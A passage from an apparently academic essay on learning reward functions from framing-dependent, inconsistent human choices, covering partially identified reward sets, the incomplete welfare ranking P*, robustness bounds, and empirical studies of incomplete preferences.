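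In the pension data, every estimate that assumes monotonicity puts the share who prefer enrolment at nearly half or more, so an employer could reasonably act on the bounds alone. In the privacy example, the share who prefer sharing could be anywhere from 40% to 65%, so the majority could prefer either option. A preference learner fitted to the consistent choosers would still give sharing the higher reward, because 53% of them prefer it, and its single reward function could not represent this uncertainty.

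## Representing the reward as a set

A learner can represent this kind of uncertainty by keeping a set of reward functions instead of a single one. This admissible reward set contains every reward function consistent with the data and the developer's stated assumptions. If more than one would remain even with unlimited data, statisticians call the reward function partially identified.

The usual response is to add assumptions until only one reward fits. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues instead follow the economist Charles Manski and describe which rewards remain possible under given assumptions. They point out that the ambiguity is harmless if all of these rewards lead to the same result in the intended application. For example, a developer who only needs to know whether trip b is better than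 trip c can leave the value of trip a undetermined.

### Why data leave more than one reward

Sometimes there are too few labels. If the noisy user compares b with c ten times and picks b seven times, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying share runs from 35% to 93%, which puts b's lead over c between −1.9 and 7.9. If b wins 66% of 10,000 answers, the interval for the lead is 1.9 to 2.1.

Other ambiguity comes from changes to the reward that leave every choice the same. Adding 100 to the value of each trip is one such change, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences. A less obvious one, potential shaping, applies when the reward scores each step of a task. It gives every situation s a number Φ(s), which is zero where the task ends, and changes the reward R for a step from s to s′ into:

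R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, Φ is 10 at the airport and 0 elsewhere, and the user travels from home to the airport and then to the destination, where the task ends. The step to the airport gains 9 and the next step loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the total is unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between complete sequences can never rule out such a change, provided Φ is the same at every starting point. Comparisons between fragments can rule it out, for example if the user says how much the ride to the airport alone is worth. Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, so a developer who only wants the best policy can ignore it.

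Some changes to a reward function leave decisions the same only while circumstances stay the same. Suppose a booking has a 10% chance of cancellation. A reward of 10 for travelling and 0 for a cancellation averages 9, and so does a reward of 9 in both cases. Someone who maximizes average reward would make the same decisions with either one, so an observer could not tell which they have. If the chance of cancellation rises to 50%, the averages become 5 and 9, and only someone with the first reward would switch to a trip worth 7 that is sure to go ahead.

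Comparisons can also reveal the order of the options without revealing the distances between them. A user who always picks b over c shows only that b is better. The noisy user, who picks b 66% of the time, shows that b leads by 2, if the choices follow the logistic formula with the divisor of 3. Skalse and colleagues note that, oddly, noisy comparisons contain more information than noiseless ones under the standard model. The distances matter when outcomes are uncertain. Values of 10, 6 and 4 for a, b and c give the same order as values of 10, 8 and 4. But a coin toss between a and c is worth 7, which is better than b in the first case and worse in the second.

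Conflict between frames leaves several rewards for a different reason. With unlimited labels under both wordings, a developer would know both columns of the trip table exactly but would still have two columns. More labels of the same kind remove only the ambiguity caused by having too few. The developer needs a different kind of comparison to rule out potential shaping. Resolving a conflict between frames requires a reason to favour one frame or a way to combine them.

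### Two ways to build the set when frames conflict

One way to build the set is to apply the agreement filter and keep every reward function that satisfies all the comparisons on which the frames agree. For the trips, the only such comparisons put b above c, so a can have any value. Ordinary training on the filtered data picks just one of these reward functions, which is why the learner ranked a against b and c without evidence.

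The other construction fits a separate reward to the labels from each frame and keeps them all. The developer can also include every weighted average of these rewards, to allow for the possibility that the right values lie somewhere between the frames. If w is the weight on the "take" column, from 0 to 1, the values are:

- a: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w
- b: 6w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + w
- c: 4w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + w

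| Weight w on "take" | a | b | c | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | b, c, a |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.25 | 3.25 | b, a, c |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 3.5 | a, b, c |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 | a, b, c |

The labels themselves cannot narrow w to a usable range. The agreed comparison requires 5 + w to exceed 3 + w, which is true for every w. The "take" label on a and b requires 2 + 8w to exceed 5 + w, so w must be above 3/7, but the "turn down" label on the same pair requires w to be below 3/7. No reward in the family satisfies both labels. A richer family would not help, because no function of the trips alone can rank a above b and also b above a.

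The developer therefore has to combine labels differently within a frame and between frames. A reward must fit every label within a frame, so the set for that frame shrinks as labels accumulate. The developer then keeps any reward that fits at least one frame, so the overall set can only grow as frames are added. This matches P*, which can lose rankings but never gain them when the welfare-relevant domain expands.

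The threshold of 3/7 is meaningful only relative to the units of the two columns. It equals 3/(3 + 4), where 4 is a's lead under "take" and 3 is its deficit under "turn down". Multiplying the "take" column by 100 would lower the threshold to 3/403, or less than 1%, without changing the order of the trips under either wording or the set of orders that the averages produce. A developer arguing that w is "probably about a half" must first explain why one unit under "take" equals one unit under "turn down".

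Averages matter for any rule based on which options are best under some reward. For example, a fourth trip might be worth 8 under "take" and 4.5 under "turn down". It would be second best under both wordings, behind a in one and b in the other, but it would have the highest average for any w between 0.2 and about 0.56. A developer who kept only the two original rewards would never see it ranked first.

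The two constructions agree about every pair of trips, ranking b above c and leaving a unranked against both, but they can disagree about gambles. A coin toss between a and b is worth more than c under both "take" (8 versus 4) and "turn down" (3.5 versus 3), so every reward in the second construction puts the coin toss above c. The first construction also includes rewards under which trip a is terrible, so it leaves the coin toss unranked against c. The second construction's extra conclusion depends on the size of the fitted values. If a were worth 0 instead of 2 under "turn down", the order of the trips would be the same, but the coin toss would be worth only 2.5 and would fall below c.

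### Necessary and possible preference

Researchers who help people choose between options with several criteria have worked with sets of value functions for decades. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, ask a person to compare a few options and then consider every value function that fits the answers. They define two relations:

- x is necessarily preferred to y if x is at least as good as y under every function in the set.
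- x is possibly preferred to y if x is at least as good as y under at least one function in the set.

When the set is the weighted averages, trip b is necessarily preferred to trip c, and trips a and b are each possibly preferred to the other. Necessary preference is transitive, because if every function puts x above y and y above z, every function puts x above z. This doesn't hold for possible preference. Trip c ranks above a when w is below 1/7, and a ranks above b when w is above 3/7, so c is possibly preferred to a and a is possibly preferred to b, but c is never preferred to b.

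Possible preference also doesn't come in degrees. Trip a beats trip b for four-sevenths of the values of w, but this does not mean that a is better with probability 57%. That would require a probability distribution over w, and the choice of units could change the percentage.

Greco and colleagues use functions that add up a separate value for each criterion. Before the person answers any questions, x is necessarily preferred to y only if x is at least as good on every criterion. Each new answer that adds information enlarges the necessary relation and shrinks the possible one, until in the limit they coincide. An answer can also settle pairs that the person never saw. Suppose the person accepts a longer journey for a better destination when both trips have the same cheap hotel. Every additive function that fits this answer also ranks the trips that way when both have the same luxury hotel.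 That ranking would be wrong for someone who minds a long journey more when it cuts into time at a good hotel. Greco and colleagues acknowledge that additivity is a rather strong assumption about how the criteria relate.

Both relations require at least one function that fits. If none does, Greco and colleagues' options are to make the functions more flexible, revise the comparisons, or accept a function that fits approximately. More flexible functions still cannot fit both labels on a and b. The agreement filter revises the comparisons by dropping that pair, and pooling accepts an approximate fit. Another option is to give each frame its own reward, which removes the conflict by letting the value of a trip depend on the wording.

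### Which rankings a set of rewards can represent

A theorem in economics shows that, under fairly general conditions, an incomplete ranking and a set of rewards are interchangeable. Standard expected utility theory assumes completeness, meaning that a person can rank any two options or call them equally good. Mathematicians and economists doubted this assumption early on. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) quotes Robert Aumann, who in 1962 found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

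Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, asked what remains when a ranking of lotteries satisfies the other axioms. A lottery here is any list of outcomes with probabilities. The other axioms require the ranking to be transitive and continuous, and require that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes their order. Dubra and colleagues prove that some set U of utility functions then represents the ranking:

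p is at least as good as q exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q, for every u in U

The conditions for representing an incomplete ranking by a set of utilities, U, cover any finite list of outcomes. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets such a ranking as the unanimous judgment of a family of complete rankings. The ranking only partly determines U, because adding weighted averages of its members, or multiplying a member by a positive number, leaves every comparison unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from the ranking whether a person has two utilities or a whole range between them.

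The theorem supports representing an incomplete ranking by a set of rewards, but P* does not always meet the theorem's conditions. In Bernheim and Rangel's three-option example, P* ranks x above y and y above z but leaves x and z unranked, so no set of rewards can represent it. A developer who kept every reward that satisfies those two rankings would also rank x above z without noticing. If the developer instead used all three pairwise choices, which form a cycle, the set would be empty, and the developer would at least see the problem. This problem does not arise in the trips example because the user follows one ordering within each wording.

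### Measuring how much the ambiguity matters

Two admissible rewards may disagree about a trivial matter or about the whole purpose of the system. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a way to measure the difference. They criticize most existing methods for picking an arbitrary reward from the set and acting as if it were correct, with no estimate of the possible loss. Their alternative has five steps:

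1. Translate each piece of feedback into a condition on the reward. A comparison becomes the condition that the preferred behaviour earn at least as much as the other.
2. Keep the rewards that satisfy every condition. They call this the feasible set.
3. Specify the application as a loss L(r, x), the cost of giving output x if r is the true reward. For planning, the loss is the gap between the best achievable return and the return of the chosen policy.
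4. Choose the output whose largest loss, over all rewards in the set, is smallest.
5. Report that largest loss. They call it the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application.

So the same feedback can be adequate for one purpose and useless for another. The worst-case rule in the fourth step is only one way to act on a set of rewards. Lazzati and Metelli use it because they have no probability distribution over the rewards.

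The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It searches the feasible set of rewards for the smallest difference m and the largest difference M between the two policies. The best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its error is at most (M − m)/2.

In one illustration, a simulated person called Alice assigns values to three kinds of objects on a road. She values a policy that always steers right 0.39 more than one that always steers left. Rob-ReL is not given this difference, only one demonstration and five comparisons. Across the rewards in the feasible set, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL outputs the midpoint, 0.20. This guarantees an error of at most 0.82, while an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The actual error is 0.19.

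The interval includes zero, so the feedback does not establish which policy Alice prefers. Someone who saw only the output of 0.20 would think it did. The system therefore has to pass on the second number too, because reporting only the midpoint reduces the set to a single reward.

Applying the same calculation to the trips shows how the two constructions differ. Lazzati and Metelli limit rewards to a fixed range, so suppose that trip values in the first construction must lie between 0 and 10:

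| Quantity | Set | Smallest to largest | Midpoint | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a minus b | Rewards fitted per frame, with averages | −3 to 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| a minus b | Every reward with b at least as good as c | −10 to 10 | 0 | 10 |
| b minus c | Rewards fitted per frame, with averages | 2 to 2 | 2 | 0 |
| b minus c | Every reward with b at least as good as c | 0 to 10 | 5 | 5 |

Fitting a reward for each frame gives an exact size for b's lead over c, while the agreed comparison alone establishes only that b is no worse than c. The rows for fitted rewards have smaller errors because fitting makes stronger assumptions about how labels relate to values.

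If the set is used to choose a reward, the safest choice can lie outside it. When the set contains only the two original columns, the reward closest to both is their midpoint, with values of 6, 5.5 and 3.5, which neither wording produced. This reward ranks a above b, so a developer who trained an assistant on it would lose the information that the pair was unranked.

Rob-ReL's guarantees require some reward to satisfy all the feedback by a positive margin ξ. The number of samples in the guarantees grows in proportion to 1/ξ², so halving the margin quadruples the number of samples. Labels that contradict each other across frames leave no margin, so a developer would have to run the calculation separately for each frame and then take the lowest minimum and the highest maximum.

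### Several utilities or one noisy utility

A developer who did not record the frames might still detect that a user has more than one set of values. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person who has two utilities and must pick one option. The person combines the utilities using a weight w that varies from one choice to the next. As a result, the choice sometimes reverses when the utilities conflict, but never when both favour the same option.

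In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the variability of a choice is proportional to the difference between one option's leads over the other under the two utilities. For a against b, the leads are 4 and −3, a difference of 7. For b against c, both leads are 2, so the difference is zero. A trip that is half a unit worse than b under both wordings is, on average, as far from b as a is, so a learner with one noisy utility would predict that the user reverses both choices equally often. Under their model, the user would reverse only the choice between a and b.

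Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people select more than one option when they cannot decide. In a simulation, one option has utilities of 9.10 and 8.88 and another has 9.47 and 3.05. Each is better on one utility, so the simulated person selects both. The person rejects an option with 7.25 and 1.79 because it is worse than the second on both utilities. From 100 such choices, the learning algorithm recovered the order of the options on each utility, though not the exact values. However, the simulated person chose by the same rule that the algorithm was built on, and the researchers had set the number of utilities to two in advance.

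Real answers would be harder to interpret. Benavoli and colleagues note that someone with a single utility may also select both options because the two are too similar to tell apart. The answer is the same in both cases, so choosing between the explanations requires an assumption about how the person decides.

### What the set takes for granted

This difficulty is part of a more general objection. Skalse and colleagues describe learning from demonstrations as inverting a model of how a person turns goals into actions, and cite Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 work on the subject. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Any behaviour fits many combinations of a reward and an error model. For the trip user, these include:

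| Assumed reward | Assumed way of choosing | Better trip, b or c |
|---|---|---|
| The "take" column | Accurate when taking, too attentive to flaws when turning down | b |
| The "turn down" column | Accurate when turning down, too impressed by strengths when taking | b |
| One column for each wording | Accurate under both | b |
| Either column with every sign reversed, matched to the wording | Always picks the worst option | c |

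All four predict the same answers, so the answers cannot rule out the last one, even though it is absurd as a description of a traveller. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a preference for simple explanations does not help, because "picks the best" is hardly simpler than "picks the worst". If the set included every such combination, it would contain a reward for each possible order of the trips, and even the ranking of b above c would be lost.

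The objection is correct that an admissible set always rests on some assumption about error, but the assumption can be modest. A developer can rank option b above option c using only Goldin and Reck's consistency principle, that a person who would choose the same option under every frame prefers it. Ranking option a at all requires an account of which wording misleads the user. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the objection by using choices as guidance without claiming that those choices reveal a hidden reward. A developer who calls the members of the set candidates for "what the user really wants" is making that claim, and so cannot use this defence.

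Even mild disagreement about how people compare options can change the set. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two accounts of how people judge short clips of behaviour. On the standard account, people compare the total reward within each clip. On the alternative, they compare each clip's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible decisions.

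Suppose a walker trying to reach a goal gets a reward of −1 for every step. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the standard account predicts that people will choose each clip equally often. The clip of steps away has a regret of 4, because the walker has wasted two steps and must retrace them, so the regret account predicts that people will choose the other clip 98% of the time. If they do, a learner using the standard account will exclude −1 per step from the set, even though it is the true reward.

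Knox and colleagues prove that if regret generates people's preferences, unlimited preferences are enough to identify a reward with the right optimal policies. They show that the standard account, in which total reward generates preferences, lacks this guarantee in several settings, including when choices contain no noise. Regret also predicted the human preferences they collected better than total reward did. They collected these preferences in a simple grid world, where people can easily see which moves are best.

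The admissible set therefore shows which comparisons the data settle and which they leave open, given these frames, this family of rewards and this account of how people choose. It cannot show that these conditions are right. If an untested third wording would lead the user to pick c over b, the set built from two wordings is too small. A set of additive functions is also too small for a user whose preferences are not additive. In both cases the developer sees a narrow set, as if good evidence had narrowed it, and Lazzati and Metelli's bound on the error no longer holds because the true reward may lie outside the set.

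Admitting more rewards to the set reduces this risk, but the comparisons then support fewer conclusions. If the value of a trip can be any function of its description, the comparison of b with c implies nothing about a trip the user has not yet seen. An assistant that must handle new trips therefore needs some restriction on the rewards. The developer has to justify that restriction with evidence other than the comparisons it is used to interpret.

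## How often the incomplete ranking settles a choice

An incomplete ranking can still settle a choice. If the assistant may book b or c, P* leaves only b. If it may book any of the three trips, P* eliminates c but leaves both a and b. The practical value of P* therefore depends on how many options it usually leaves. Bouacida and Martin (2020) counted the remaining options in one laboratory data set and one field data set in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*.

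### Payment plans and groceries

The laboratory data come from a 2006 experiment by Manzini and Mariotti, in which 102 Italian students chose among plans for receiving €48 over nine months. The plans had rising, falling or equal instalments, or left most of the money until the end. Each student made 22 choices, facing every possible menu of two, three or four plans once with two instalments and once with three. The choices of 54 students contained a cycle.

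The field data cover ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 Americans who lived alone. Bouacida and Martin combined each month's purchases into one basket, giving 120 baskets per household. They treated each basket as a choice from all the baskets in the household's history that it could have afforded that month. Every household's choices contained a cycle.

The grocery study had to amend the definition of P*. If a household's budget never let it choose between two baskets in the same month, it never chose either one over the other, so the original definition would rank each above the other. The amended definition ranks x above y only if the household also chose x at least once when y was available. A preference learner needs the same amendment, because most pairs of responses never appear together in its data.

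They also tested a more cautious ranking, the transitive core, which Nishimura proposed in 2018. It starts from every pair in which x beats y, meaning that the person chose x at least once when y was available. It keeps x above y only if every option that beats x also beats y, and x beats every option that y beats. It agrees with P* for the trips. In Bernheim and Rangel's three-option example, where the pairwise choices form a cycle, P* still identifies x as the only optimum, but the transitive core ranks none of the options. It doesn't rank x above y because z beats x but not y, and the other pairs fail for similar reasons.

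To measure sharpness, Bouacida and Martin use Selten's index, which is the share of choices that a ranking predicts correctly minus the share of the options that it leaves. Neither ranking overrules a choice used to build it, so the first share is always 1. Leaving one option out of two scores 0.5, and leaving both scores 0. Larger menus allow higher scores, so each result needs comparing with the best possible score for its data set. The results cover only people whose choices contained a cycle:

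| | Payment plans | Groceries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that P* ranks | 80% | 99.2% |
| Pairs that the transitive core ranks | 76% | 98.5% |
| Options left by P*, on average | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Options left by the transitive core, on average | 1.38 | 1.60 |
| Selten's index for P* | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Selten's index for the transitive core | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Best possible index | 0.58 | 0.96 |

The average menu of payment plans had about 2.5 options, which P* reduced to an average of 1.32. Since P* always leaves at least one plan, it must have settled at least 68% of these choices. About half of the 54 students had only one unranked pair out of 12, but P* ranked half the pairs or fewer for 9% of the students.

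In the grocery data, P* contained a cycle for 19% of households, which can happen when the data lack choices from some sets. The transitive core never contained one, so its extra caution gave some protection against incomplete data.

### Which inconsistencies make the ranking vague

P* does not rank a pair if the person has chosen each option over the other. Longer cycles remove pairs from the ranking only if they contain such a direct conflict. The students had 2.4 direct conflicts on average, and each one lowered Selten's index by about 0.05. In the grocery data, the total number of cycles explained only 4% of the variation in the index between households. Direct conflicts, the options involved in them, and the number of pairs the data covered together explained about 65%.

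It matters which options conflict because a conflict between two poor options does not affect the choice when a better one is available. Suppose someone ranks four options w, x, y, z from best to worst. If w and x conflict, both remain in all four menus that contain them. If y and z conflict, both remain only in the menu {y, z}. For the students, which options conflicted and the number of direct conflicts together explained 99% of the variation.

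How often the transitive core settles a choice also depends on how many three-option cycles contain no direct conflict, because each such cycle removes three pairs that P* would keep.

When a preference learner samples several responses and looks for the best, reversals among the leading candidates would therefore do the most harm, while reversals among bad responses would do little.

### How much the test shows

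An earlier version of *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* found that P* gave no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns of choice but made tight predictions for most observed ones. Its guidance about the payment plans also made sense, because it was consistent with a dislike of delay.

The 2020 version simulates people who choose at random. In the payment experiment, P* ranked half the pairs or fewer for 94% of the simulated students, and the average index was 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the real students. The real students contradict themselves far less often than the simulated ones, so P* ranks more of their pairs.

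The simulated grocery shoppers spent the same amounts as the real ones but filled their baskets at random. P* still ranked 97.9% of their pairs, with an index of 0.94, probably because budgets varied from month to month. A household that spent $300 in one month and $200 in another could usually have bought the $200 basket in the first month but could not have afforded the $300 basket in the second. P* then ranks the $300 basket higher, whatever it contained. The grocery result is therefore weak evidence that P* ranks so many pairs because people choose consistently.

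Bouacida and Martin also built the rankings without some of the choices and used them to predict the missing ones. When one menu was omitted, 91% of the time the plan the student chose from it was among those P* did not eliminate. For groceries, the figure was 69%, even though P* left more baskets than before, 1.94 on average. The transitive core did better, at 94% and 80%, partly because it eliminates fewer options. P* can eliminate an option that was chosen from a menu the analyst has not observed, although it never does so for the choices used to build it.

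Nobody deliberately varied the framing in either data set. The conflicts arise across menus, prices and months, though packaging, hunger or the order of a list may have contributed. Bouacida and Martin warn that P* could be less sharp where someone manipulates the framing. The options also differ from those a preference learner deals with. The payment menus never had more than four plans, and a shopper can buy slightly more or less of any food, whereas two answers to a prompt rarely differ only in quantity.

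### When framing effects are small

A theorem by Bernheim and Rangel gives more general reassurance. As anomalies shrink and a person's choices come ever closer to maximizing a single continuous utility function, P* eventually ranks any option above all those that are worse by a given margin, however small. Only near-ties stay unranked, and the welfare optima converge on the options with the highest utility.

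The trips show how small the anomalies must be for P* to rank the options. Halfway between the two wordings, a leads b by 0.5 and c by 2.5, and the wording moves each lead by 3.5 in either direction. P* would rank a above c if the effect of the wording shrank to below five-sevenths of its size, and a above b if it shrank to below one-seventh. P* is therefore too coarse only where framing effects are large compared with the gap between the options. This can still be a problem for a developer who needs to distinguish good responses from slightly better ones, because even a weak frame can reverse a close comparison.

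In the theorem, anomalies also count as small only if every choice, in every situation in the domain, is close to the best available. Someone who chooses well 999 times and very badly once does not meet this standard.

### More frames and stray answers

Adding frames to the domain can only make P* coarser. If each new frame reversed a tenth of the pairs still ranked, P* would still rank 59% of its original pairs after five new frames and 12% after twenty. The decline would be slower if different frames tended to reverse the same pairs. Two developers who studied the same user could therefore report different rankings, and the one who tested more frames would report the coarser one.

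Stray errors have a similar effect even within a single frame. Suppose someone prefers b to c but picks c by mistake 2% of the time. The chance that they pick b every time is 82% over ten answers, 36% over 50 and 13% over 100. P*, taken literally, therefore becomes less informative as the developer collects more labels.

Such errors had few opportunities to occur in the payment experiment, because each pair of plans appeared together in only four menus. When Bouacida and Martin left out four of the eleven menus, the average number of direct conflicts fell from 2.4 to 1.9.

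### Tolerating exceptions

A developer can keep stray answers from leaving a pair unranked by setting a tolerance threshold and ranking x above y if x wins at least that share of the answers in each frame. The noisy trip user picks b over c 66% of the time under both wordings, so b ranks above c with a 60% threshold but not with a 70% threshold. Any threshold above one half leaves a and b unranked, because a wins most of their comparisons under one wording and b wins most under the other.

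Bernheim and Rangel discuss a looser rule, the preponderance criterion, which follows what a person ordinarily chooses and ignores rare exceptions. They object that frequency has no single meaning, since an analyst can add as many variants of a frame as they like. A rare frame may also be the one in which people decide best, for example if only that frame presents the information clearly. Applying a threshold within each frame avoids much of this difficulty, because common frames then get no more weight than rare ones.

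P* is the finest ranking that never overrules a choice, so a threshold that adds pairs to P* must overrule some. With a threshold of 90%, the developer may dismiss up to a tenth of the choices in every frame and must argue that those choices are mistakes.

A threshold can also produce cycles. Suppose that, within one frame, a person ranks three options in the order x, y, z on a third of days, y, z, x on another third and z, x, y on the rest. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each on two-thirds of days, so a threshold of 60% ranks the three options in a cycle. Raising the threshold to 90% prevents cycles of three, but the same construction with ten options produces a cycle in which each option beats the next on 90% of days.

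If choices within each frame follow the Bradley–Terry model, such cycles cannot occur. The option chosen more than half the time then has the higher reward in that frame, and a ranking by reward cannot contain a cycle. The developer recovers the guarantee of no cycles by assuming a model of error, an assumption P* does not need.

### Whether people know they are undecided

A pair of options may be unranked because the person is truly undecided, or because they have a firm preference but made a mistake. Some economists try to tell which by letting people decline to rank options.

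In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people online to compare gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or say they did not know. An algorithm then estimated each person's preferences and used them to choose a gamble in a question the person never faced. It ignored every "don't know", so participants had a reason to give that answer when a forced choice might distort the estimate. The set-up closely resembles a preference learner that acts for its user.

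Although 39% of participants said at least once that they did not know, they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. Indecision was distinct from indifference, which participants reported in about 5% of comparisons. When the researchers made the options more complex and ambiguous, the share who expressed indecision at least once rose to 76%.

Participants also answered the same questions in a format that forced them to choose. They violated transitivity much more often in that format, and comparisons they had called undecided or equal accounted for about a third of the violations. But 95% of participants also reversed at least one strict preference, ranking a pair one way when they could answer "don't know" and the other way when they had to choose. A "don't know" button would therefore miss many of the pairs that P* leaves unranked.

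People reversed their choices most often on the questions that others said they could not answer. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret this as evidence that many reversals reflect indecision that people do not notice or report. But difficult questions could produce the same pattern by causing more mistakes, and each format repeated only one comparison, too few to measure how often answers reverse by chance. Participants did tend to express indecision about gambles that were far apart, which suggests that they were weighing large advantages against large drawbacks, as with trips a and b.

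Other experiments also find indecision that errors do not easily explain:

- *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) let some people postpone a choice. Most of those who did so departed from utility maximization mainly by hesitating, and a model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted them better than rational choice did.
- *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) let people select several options at once. One of three models with stable preferences, which allow for indifference or incompleteness, explained nearly 60% of them well.
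- *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) found that about half its participants behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, a pattern that choice mistakes could not explain.
- Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, found that choices which violate standard expected utility theory often fit no flexible model of complete preferences either.

These experiments make it reasonable to leave some pairs unranked, at least for gambles and simple goods. They do not show that people are usually undecided about a pair when their choice reverses with the wording. The trip user could answer firmly under each wording and never ask for a "don't know" button.

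### The missing measurement

None of these studies reports how many responses P* would leave in a data set used to train reward models. Reversal rates for pairs aren't enough to calculate this, because it also depends on which pairs P* ranks. Suppose P* ranks three of the six pairs among four responses. If one response beats the other three, the choice is settled, but if one response loses to the other three, three responses remain.

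To measure this, a developer would need several responses to each prompt, comparisons of all of them under deliberately varied frames, and repeated answers from the same annotators within each frame. The developer could then report the average number of responses left per prompt, and how it changes with the number of frames and the tolerance threshold. The earlier test, in which three AI judges compared pairs of answers in both orders, gives only a rough indication. If order caused every reversal, P* could rank at most 75%, 56% or 24% of those pairs, depending on the judge. But each judge answered only once per order, so some of the reversals may be chance.

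## Narrowing the ranking by dropping frames or asking more questions

When P* leaves several options open, a developer with good reason to distrust certain answers can remove the choice situations that produced them from the welfare-relevant domain. This keeps every existing ranking between options and may add new ones, so the developer can get a finer ranking from the data already collected. Otherwise, the developer can ask new questions whose answers would settle the pairs that are still unranked.

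### Removing choices that rest on a misunderstanding

Dropping either wording would rank all three trips, but dropping "turn down" puts a first and dropping "take" puts it last. So getting a complete ranking can't be the reason for dropping a wording. Bernheim and Rangel suggest removing a choice situation when the person misperceived the options and so believed they were choosing from a different set. This can happen when someone attends to only some of the options, forgets a relevant fact, or wrongly predicts what an option would lead to.

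In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, someone chooses x when they hear both options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we would trust the choice of x. In another, an American visitor to Britain looks only to the left before stepping into the road, despite knowing that traffic comes from the right. Bernheim and Rangel would set that choice aside and look instead at situations where the same pedestrian is visibly watching the traffic.

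On this account, a mistake is a false belief about the options. A user who knows everything about both trips, but gives more weight to flaws when turning one down, has made no mistake of this kind.

Misreading "turn down" as "take" does not explain the reversals in the trip data. A user who misread the question that way would name a when asked about a and b, and the assistant would record a choice of b. That matches the data, as does the recorded choice of c over a. But the user would also name b when asked about b and c, so the assistant would record c, and it actually recorded b.

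Bernheim and Rangel also consider keeping the choices that fit together and ignoring isolated anomalies, but they point out that any behaviour is coherent if one looks at a small enough part of it. The trip user's answers are coherent within each wording, so coherence gives no reason to prefer one wording to the other.

### Asking people which of their choices should count

The assistant could tell the user that the two answers conflict and ask which one to follow. Bernheim and Rangel object that a choice between choices is just another choice situation. Adding it to the domain makes the ranking finer only if the developer also removes the rejected answer. Doing so gives the new choice a higher status than the old one, which nothing in the choices themselves justifies.

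The wording of the new question may also affect the answer. The assistant could ask "Which answer should I follow?" or "Which answer should I ignore?", and a user whose preference reverses between choosing what to take and choosing what to turn down might reverse here too. The developer could then ask which of those answers should count, and so on without end. Answers at one level may also contradict answers at the next.

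The difficulty is even clearer when people choose one thing in advance and another in the moment. Any decision about which choice to trust must be made before the moment, so it is also a choice made in advance and can hardly be neutral between the two.

Bernheim adds that if well-being can depend on the situation as well as on the option chosen, the answer would not reveal which situation leaves the person better off. Picking one decision problem over another shows only what the person prefers while picking, and facing either problem without having picked it may be a different experience.

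### Suspect answers in annotation

Bernheim and Rangel accept simple evidence of misunderstanding, such as a test showing that the person ignored critical information, or the person's own statement that they had overlooked something. Annotation offers several counterparts:

- An annotator fails a question about what the two responses say.
- The page records that the annotator never scrolled to the second response.
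- The annotator submits a choice in less time than it takes to read both responses.

The last criterion allows removing answers given under time pressure only if the developer can show that the pressure stopped annotators from taking in the options. People also answer quickly when one response is clearly better, so removing every fast answer would discard some of the most reliable comparisons.

A developer should also apply these checks whichever response the annotator picked, because checking only the surprising answers would build the developer's own ranking into the data. Where the evidence is incomplete, Bernheim and Rangel suggest classifying a situation as provisionally suspect and reporting how the conclusions change when it is excluded. If b ranks above c either way, the developer doesn't need to decide whether the situation is suspect to rank them.

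### Why order effects resist this treatment

Suppose an annotator reads only the first response and picks it if it looks acceptable. Whether x or y comes first, the annotator never sees the other. Both choices rest on a misperception, so the developer has to remove both, which leaves no evidence for ranking x and y. Now suppose the annotator reads both responses carefully and still leans towards whichever came first. Neither choice rests on a misperception, so the developer has no grounds to remove either, and x and y again stay unranked.

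Any general argument against showing response x first applies equally to showing y first, because the two orders differ only in which response comes first. Wordings differ in content, so a developer can argue, for example, that one is harder to understand. No order is neutral either, since an annotator comparing two texts has to read one of them first. Asking for a separate rating of each response avoids the problem only by changing the format of the annotator's answer, which is also a frame.

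### Choosing the question that matters most

New questions cost effort, and *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) warns that too many of them can lower the quality of the answers. A learner that keeps a set of rewards can use the set to decide what to ask. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, base the decision on regret, the amount by which an action falls short of the best available one under a given reward. For each action they find the largest regret under any reward in the set, and then they look for questions that would bring down the smallest of these figures. (The same figures can also guide the choice of action.)

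Recall that if w is the weight on the "take" column, trip a is worth 2 + 8w and trip b is worth 5 + w. Booking a could cost the user 3, if w is 0, and booking b could cost 4, if w is 1. Before any further questions, the assistant can therefore guarantee a loss of no more than 3. Suppose for now that the user has one true value of w and answers accordingly:

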